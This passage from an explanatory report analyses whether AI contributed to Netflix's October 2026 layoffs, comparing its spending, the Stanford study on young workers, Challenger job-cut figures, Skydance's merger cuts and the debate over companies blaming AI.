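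Netflix may have had reasons not to wait for people to resign. Resignations do not match the numbers and teams a company wants to cut, and the best employees often find new jobs first. A quick cut also saves money sooner, but that reason is about costs and would apply whether or not the managers expected anything from AI.

This explanation is the hardest to rule out, because a few executives' expectations leave so little evidence. That is also a reason to be careful with it, since almost any layoff at a technology company in 2026 would fit the idea that its managers were optimistic about AI.

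### Whether AI spending left less money for salaries

AI can lead to layoffs even if it does none of the work of the people laid off. A company may employ fewer people to pay for more computers and AI services. Of the three explanations, this one is closest to what Netflix said, since the memo describes the cuts as a choice about where to put people and money. If this explanation is right, the accounts would show a clear rise in spending on computing while payroll fell.

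Netflix's spending on property and equipment shows no sign of a surge. In Netflix's accounts, this spending is the difference between the cash the business generates and its free cash flow.

| Quarter | Spending on property and equipment |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $156 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $165 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $240 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $196 million |
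| Second quarter of 2026 | $219 million |

Netflix is mostly a customer for AI, so the argument that huge spending on AI data centers could squeeze payrolls does not apply to it as it does to the biggest technology companies. Over the latest four quarters, Netflix spent $820 million on property and equipment, or 1.7% of revenue, and that includes offices and studio equipment as well as computers. This spending was 40% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but lower than at the end of 2025. In the second quarter, Netflix spent more than 20 times as much buying back its own shares as it did on property and equipment.

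These figures would leave out much of Netflix's AI spending, however. Fees for rented computers or another firm's AI models count as running costs and reduce the operating margin immediately. Netflix has not said how much it pays in such fees.

If Netflix spent $1,000 a month on AI tools for each of the 6,000 people in its product division, the bill would be $72 million a year, enough to pay for 240 employees who cost $300,000 each. That could account for some of the lost jobs, but far from all of them. AI for subscribers could cost much more. Netflix had 335.7 million members in mid-2026, so even $1 a year for each member would come to about $336 million, slightly more than the $300 million Netflix would save by cutting 1,000 jobs at the same average cost. Both AI prices are assumptions, and the real ones could be much lower or higher.

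Even if AI spending did rise by hundreds of millions of dollars, it would be only one of many new costs, including live sports and video podcasts. Savings from payroll can't be traced to any one of them, so someone could say just as accurately that spending on football games displaced the engineers.

The annual report due in early 2027 might help a little, because Netflix's technology and development costs include much of its engineers' pay. If Netflix employs fewer engineers in 2027 but these costs keep rising quickly, spending on AI would be an obvious possible explanation. Higher pay for the remaining engineers would have the same effect, so Netflix would still need to explain the increase.

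### What research on AI and employment can add

Economists have tried to measure AI's effect on jobs by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to it. One well-known American study found a decline in employment among young workers.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in 2025. Using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, they found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. This figure measures a gap between groups, not the share of young workers who were laid off. The gap can grow because companies hire fewer beginners for exposed jobs, or because employment grows faster elsewhere.

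The economists compared jobs within the same company, so that a company's general troubles would not look like an effect of AI. If a company loses a big customer and cuts every type of job by 6%, the method attributes none of the cut to AI. If it cuts its AI-exposed jobs by 10% and the others by 2%, the method attributes the difference to AI, even though the company may have had another reason for it.

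Employment of more experienced workers in the same AI-exposed jobs held steady or kept growing. This suggests employers were not replacing experienced staff with AI on a large scale.

The comparison with less exposed jobs helps separate the effect of AI from other causes. If hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little AI exposure, at least part of the decline would have another cause, such as a weaker economy. A study that looked only at exposed jobs could easily attribute the whole decline to AI.

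Netflix's list of hardest-hit teams also calls for caution. The company cut film and television executives as well as engineers, so the cuts probably had some cause in common. AI could still help explain why engineers fared worse, but testing that would require knowing what share of each team lost their jobs, which Netflix has not published.

The decline the Stanford economists found was also among young workers. Netflix dismissed about 1,000 people, and nobody has published their ages. The eight named in the press were managers or above, so they were probably not beginners. A company that needed fewer beginners because of AI could advertise fewer junior jobs, without a mass layoff.

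If most of the people Netflix dismissed were experienced, the study gives some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that AI was the main cause. Its payroll records end in 2025, before much of AI's recent progress, and Netflix is far from a typical employer. An unusually large share of its staff work on software, it pays them very well, and it has more to gain than most companies from doing the same work with fewer of them.

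An average can also hide what happened at individual companies. Imagine 100 companies with 1,000 engineers each. AI leads ten of them to lay off 90 engineers each, and it leads the other 90 to hire ten each because software has become cheaper to make. The total number of engineers does not change, so a national study would find no effect on employment, although AI caused all 900 layoffs. Conversely, AI could reduce employment across a country while one company cuts jobs only because its sales are disappointing.

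To determine whether AI played a part in the layoffs, a researcher would need Netflix's internal records of when each team began using AI, how much work the team completed before and after, and what department heads wrote when they chose which jobs to cut.

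## The 2026 layoffs in technology and media

Netflix cut about 1,000 jobs in October 2026, in a year when American technology companies announced more job cuts than in 2025 and media companies announced far fewer. The cuts came after technology layoffs had peaked in the spring, and in a month when employers nationwide announced relatively few. Hollywood's largest cuts may still be to come, because Skydance, the company formed when Paramount bought Warner Bros. Discovery, is looking for billions of dollars in savings.

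### How many job cuts companies announced

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work, publishes a widely quoted count of job cuts. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives these figures for cuts that US-based employers announced from January to November.

| Industry | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
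| Technology | 153,536 | 178,450 | +16% |
| Media, including news | 17,163 | 6,305 | −63% |
| News only | 2,254 | 2,450 | +9% |
| Entertainment and leisure | 23,518 | 21,237 | −10% |

The overall 41% fall in job cuts overstates the improvement for most workers, because federal agencies made enormous cuts in 2025 and few in 2026. Excluding government jobs, cuts through August were down only 15% from a year earlier, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026).

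Technology companies announced most of their 2026 job cuts before September. They announced 71,603 in April and May, 40% of their total through November. At the end of August, their total for the year was 52% higher than at the same point in 2025. Over the next three months they announced about 23,000 cuts, compared with 51,000 a year earlier, and the gap shrank to 16%.

Netflix therefore acted about five months after the May peak. *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that employers of all kinds announced 43,994 cuts in October, 71% fewer than in October 2025 and the fewest for that month since 2023. If Netflix's leaders had wanted to hide a layoff among many others, May would have been a much better month.

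News organizations cut slightly more jobs than in 2025, while the rest of the media industry cut 74% fewer. That drop is surprising given how many people in Hollywood were worried about their jobs that year, and it may partly reflect how the firm sorts companies into industries.

Subtracting the other months leaves only 651 media cuts for September and October together, so the firm can't have counted all 1,000 Netflix jobs as media cuts. If Netflix's cuts were proportional to staff, about 680 were in the United States and Canada, so the media figure would be too small even if the firm counted only American jobs. The firm more likely put Netflix under technology or under entertainment and leisure, which also covers hotels and restaurants. A thousand jobs would add 16% to the media total but less than 1% to the technology total.

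*Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) lists Netflix with eBay and the games company Electronic Arts among the technology employers that made cuts in October. It cites the layoff tracker TrueUp, which had recorded 196,349 people affected by technology layoffs in 2026 by October 23. That is about 25,000 more than the Challenger figure for the end of October, probably because TrueUp defines technology more broadly or includes more jobs abroad. Netflix would account for about 0.5% of TrueUp's total.

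### Why announced cuts differ from completed layoffs

The Challenger figures measure companies' planned job cuts. CME Group (2025), the exchange operator, explains that an announced cut may eliminate a vacant position or cancel a hiring plan, and that it may take effect immediately, years later or never. CME Group (2026) adds that the count does not separate layoffs from attrition, in which a company doesn't replace people who leave. The count also misses jobs that companies eliminate in small batches over a long period.

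When a company announces a range or a plan lasting several years, the firm records the announced figure. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such a plan can be counted in a single month even though the jobs disappear over four years. In Netflix's October round, by contrast, staff lost access to their email on the day of the announcement.

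These rules could also make similar companies look very different. The firm might have counted none of Netflix's 1,000 job cuts if Netflix had made them through attrition.

### What the official figures show

Government data look much less alarming than the layoff announcements. In November, when employers announced 75,321 cuts, new claims for unemployment benefits fell to their lowest level in decades, according to *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (Horsley and Martin, 2026). The unemployment rate dipped from 4.1% to 4%.

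Total employment fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That figure is the number of people who started jobs minus the number who left them. Since there were so few new claims for benefits, the drop was most likely due to slow hiring rather than unusually high layoffs.

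Slow hiring makes it harder for people laid off from Netflix to find new jobs. From January to August, technology companies announced plans to hire 19,751 people. That was more than three times as many as a year earlier, but only one planned hire for every eight announced cuts. Media companies announced no hiring plans. Companies fill many jobs without announcing them, so there are more openings than these figures include, but prospects are probably still poor for people who commission television.

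The official statistics closest to Netflix's business are those for the information sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates layoffs and dismissals in each sector from a monthly survey of job openings and turnover. Its figures cover completed layoffs, including small ones that nobody announced. The information sector includes film studios, broadcasters, streaming services, publishers, phone companies and many software companies, but it leaves out much of what people call the technology industry. Many of Amazon's workers count under retail or warehousing, and companies that write software to order count under professional services. The sector's layoffs could therefore stay flat in a year when technology companies announced 178,450 cuts.

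Official figures also lag behind layoff announcements. If Netflix kept laid-off staff on its payroll for the 60-day notice period, they still counted as employed in November, a month after they stopped working.

### How Netflix compares with other companies

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among the largest technology employers to cut staff in 2026, Gonzales reports. In *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), the Chinese financial portal CFi.CN reports that the payments company Block, the social media company Snap and the workplace software maker Atlassian announced large layoffs and attributed them to AI. The table compares those three with Netflix, Skydance and Procter & Gamble, which is outside technology and media but shows how the AI explanation has spread.

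| Company | Job cuts | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | About 1,000, or 6% of staff, in October 2026 | Discipline about priorities, with no known mention of AI |
| Skydance | Buyouts from October 2026, and reportedly up to 8,000 layoffs from early 2027 | Savings after the merger |
| Block, Snap and Atlassian | Large layoffs during 2026 | AI |
| Procter & Gamble | 20% to 30% of product-supply staff by 2030 | Several, including AI |

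Netflix's layoffs have least in common with Skydance's. After a merger, a company can close duplicate legal and personnel departments and drop duplicate technology. Netflix cut heavily in the same kinds of teams, but it had dropped its own bid for Warner in February and had no duplicates to remove.

Skydance also owns traditional television businesses, including CBS and CNN, which lose money when viewers give up cable. Netflix has no cable channels, and its revenue was still growing by more than 11% a year.

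Netflix's layoffs more closely resemble those at technology companies. A profitable business that lays off engineers while its spending rises is usually moving money from one use to another, and Peters and Sarandos described their decision in roughly those terms. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, as saying that technology companies were still announcing most of the cuts as "investments in the technology [AI] reshape organizations". Netflix did not say that its savings would go to AI, and it spends far less on computers than the companies building AI data centers.

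Block, Snap and Atlassian, unlike Netflix, named AI as a cause of their layoffs. Netflix cut many of the kinds of jobs a software company would, but it also dismissed film and television executives.

Going by Netflix's explanation, Challenger would probably count its layoffs as "restructuring", a category that covered 73,649 cuts through August, or 14% of the total. A separate category, "cost-cutting", had about half as many. The category depends on how a company describes its decision, and a chief executive who wants to reassure investors has a reason to call it restructuring.

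### The Paramount and Warner merger cuts

On October 6, after the merger received final approval, Skydance's chief executive, David Ellison, warned staff about job cuts, promising "difficult decisions that affect our workforce", The A.V. Club reported in *That's all, folks* (2026). Netflix announced its own layoffs eight days later.

Skydance began its staff cuts on October 26 by offering some employees buyouts, or payments for agreeing to leave, according to *Skydance Offers Some Employee Buyouts Following Warner Merger* (2026) on the Los Angeles site MyNewsLA. By early December, people who had accepted were leaving, including journalists at CNN and CBS News. The same site's *Skydance Plans Broad Layoffs* (2026) relayed a report that larger rounds would follow early in 2027. Aurum's *Warner Bros Layoffs Could Hit 8,000 as Skydance Hunts $6B* (2026) noted that cuts in the games division have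 already begun.

The figure of 8,000 jobs comes from one unnamed source, and Skydance disputes it. The company says it has never disclosed a target for job cuts, which leaves open whether it has one. Goldberg (2026), in *Warner Bros. Mood Glum Amid Skydance Layoff Chatter*, also called the report disputed and described a grim mood among Warner staff.

If the source is right, Skydance would cut about half of Warner's jobs in the United States and Canada. That implies Warner has around 16,000 employees there, roughly as many as Netflix had worldwide before it laid off about one in 16.

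Skydance is under financial pressure that Netflix does not face. It wants to save more than $6 billion a year and has nearly $87 billion of debt, according to *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs* (Lang, 2026). At an assumed rate of 6%, that debt would cost about $5.2 billion a year in interest. Netflix spent almost that much buying back its own shares in the third quarter alone.

Even 8,000 layoffs would not be enough for Skydance to reach its savings target. If each job cost $300,000 a year, the middle estimate used earlier for Netflix, the layoffs would save $2.4 billion, or 40% of the target. Skydance would have to find the rest in programming, marketing, property and technology, or cut more jobs.

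If the merger leads to eight thousand layoffs, they would exceed all the media cuts that Challenger counted from January to November. Media companies may therefore have postponed layoffs during a quiet 2026 rather than avoided them. The film and television staff Netflix laid off in October may soon compete for work with thousands of people from Warner.

### How often employers blame AI

From January to November, employers cited AI as the reason for 142,393 job cuts, or 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The monthly figures have varied widely. The September figure in this table is the remainder after subtracting the other months.

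| Month in 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| August | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

AI was the most common reason for cuts every month from March to July. At the end of August it still led for the year, with 22% of cuts compared with 20% for market and economic conditions. Economic conditions then came first in September, October and November. They have probably also overtaken AI for the year, because that would require only about 12,000 of the 87,000 cuts in September and October.

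In the first part of the year, technology companies cited AI most often as a reason for layoffs, but in November much of the increase came from consumer goods companies and insurers. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for the industry, and Allstate named AI as one factor in its cuts.

The firm appears to count each job under a single reason, since its August figures by reason add up exactly to the total. But companies rarely have only one reason for cutting jobs. Procter & Gamble gave several, so someone had to decide which to record.

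### The dispute over blaming AI

Critics think many companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs, a practice often called "AI washing". A chief executive who blames weak sales or overhiring admits a problem, while one who says AI can now do the work makes the same layoffs look like progress, which investors may reward.

The trade publication Human Resources Director points out that the firm records the reasons employers give but does not verify them, which supports the critics. The publication has also reported that labor-market data do not yet show AI replacing workers at scale, and the low number of benefit claims in November is consistent with that.

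The national data are good evidence against the claim that AI is causing mass unemployment, but they are little help in judging whether Block or Snap told the truth. The 142,393 cuts amount to fewer than one in every thousand American jobs, so the unemployment rate would hardly have moved even if AI had caused all of them.

The monthly swings give the critics better evidence. AI did not become less capable between May and October, yet the number of cuts blamed on it fell by 97%. Total cuts fell by only 55%, so the overall decline doesn't explain the whole drop. Some of the volatility arises because a few very large announcements can dominate a month. Even so, the figures seem to depend more on what companies announce and how they describe it than on what the technology can do.

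Procter & Gamble cannot know in 2026 exactly which jobs AI will be able to do in 2030, so its long-range target rests on a forecast that may be sincere but wrong.

Others suspect that companies hide AI's role. Saying that software has replaced employees may frighten those who remain, and it can attract criticism from unions, customers and politicians. Netflix has a particular reason to be careful because it depends on writers and actors who went on strike partly over AI. A company in that position can truthfully call its layoffs a reorganization even if AI contributed to them.

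Any of the 73,649 cuts in Challenger's restructuring category through August could involve AI. Employers hardly ever used the more neutral technical labels, with only 1,353 cuts listed under "technological update (automation)" and 12 under an update that was "possibly AI". Companies that use AI to do the work of people who resign may not appear in the count.

This evidence is weaker than the critics' because it shows only that companies could be concealing AI's role, not that they are. Stronger evidence would be internal documents, or former employees describing how AI systems took over their work at a company that had attributed its layoffs to something else.

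People disagree partly because they mean different things by an AI layoff. Discussing the April figures, Andy Challenger said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" (quoted in CME Group, 2026). He meant that companies were spending on AI what they used to spend on salaries. If a company dismisses 500 engineers to pay for a data center, and no AI does the work they did, the company can honestly say that AI led to the layoffs, and a critic would also be right that AI did not replace anyone.

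Almost no employers blamed AI for their layoffs in October, and Netflix did not either. If it had, and the firm had counted all 1,000 of its job cuts, October's total of AI-related cuts would have been 79% higher. Not mentioning AI while laying off so many engineers would have been unusual in May, when employers attributed 40% of their cuts to AI. Because it was normal by October, Netflix's silence is even weaker evidence of what its managers were thinking.
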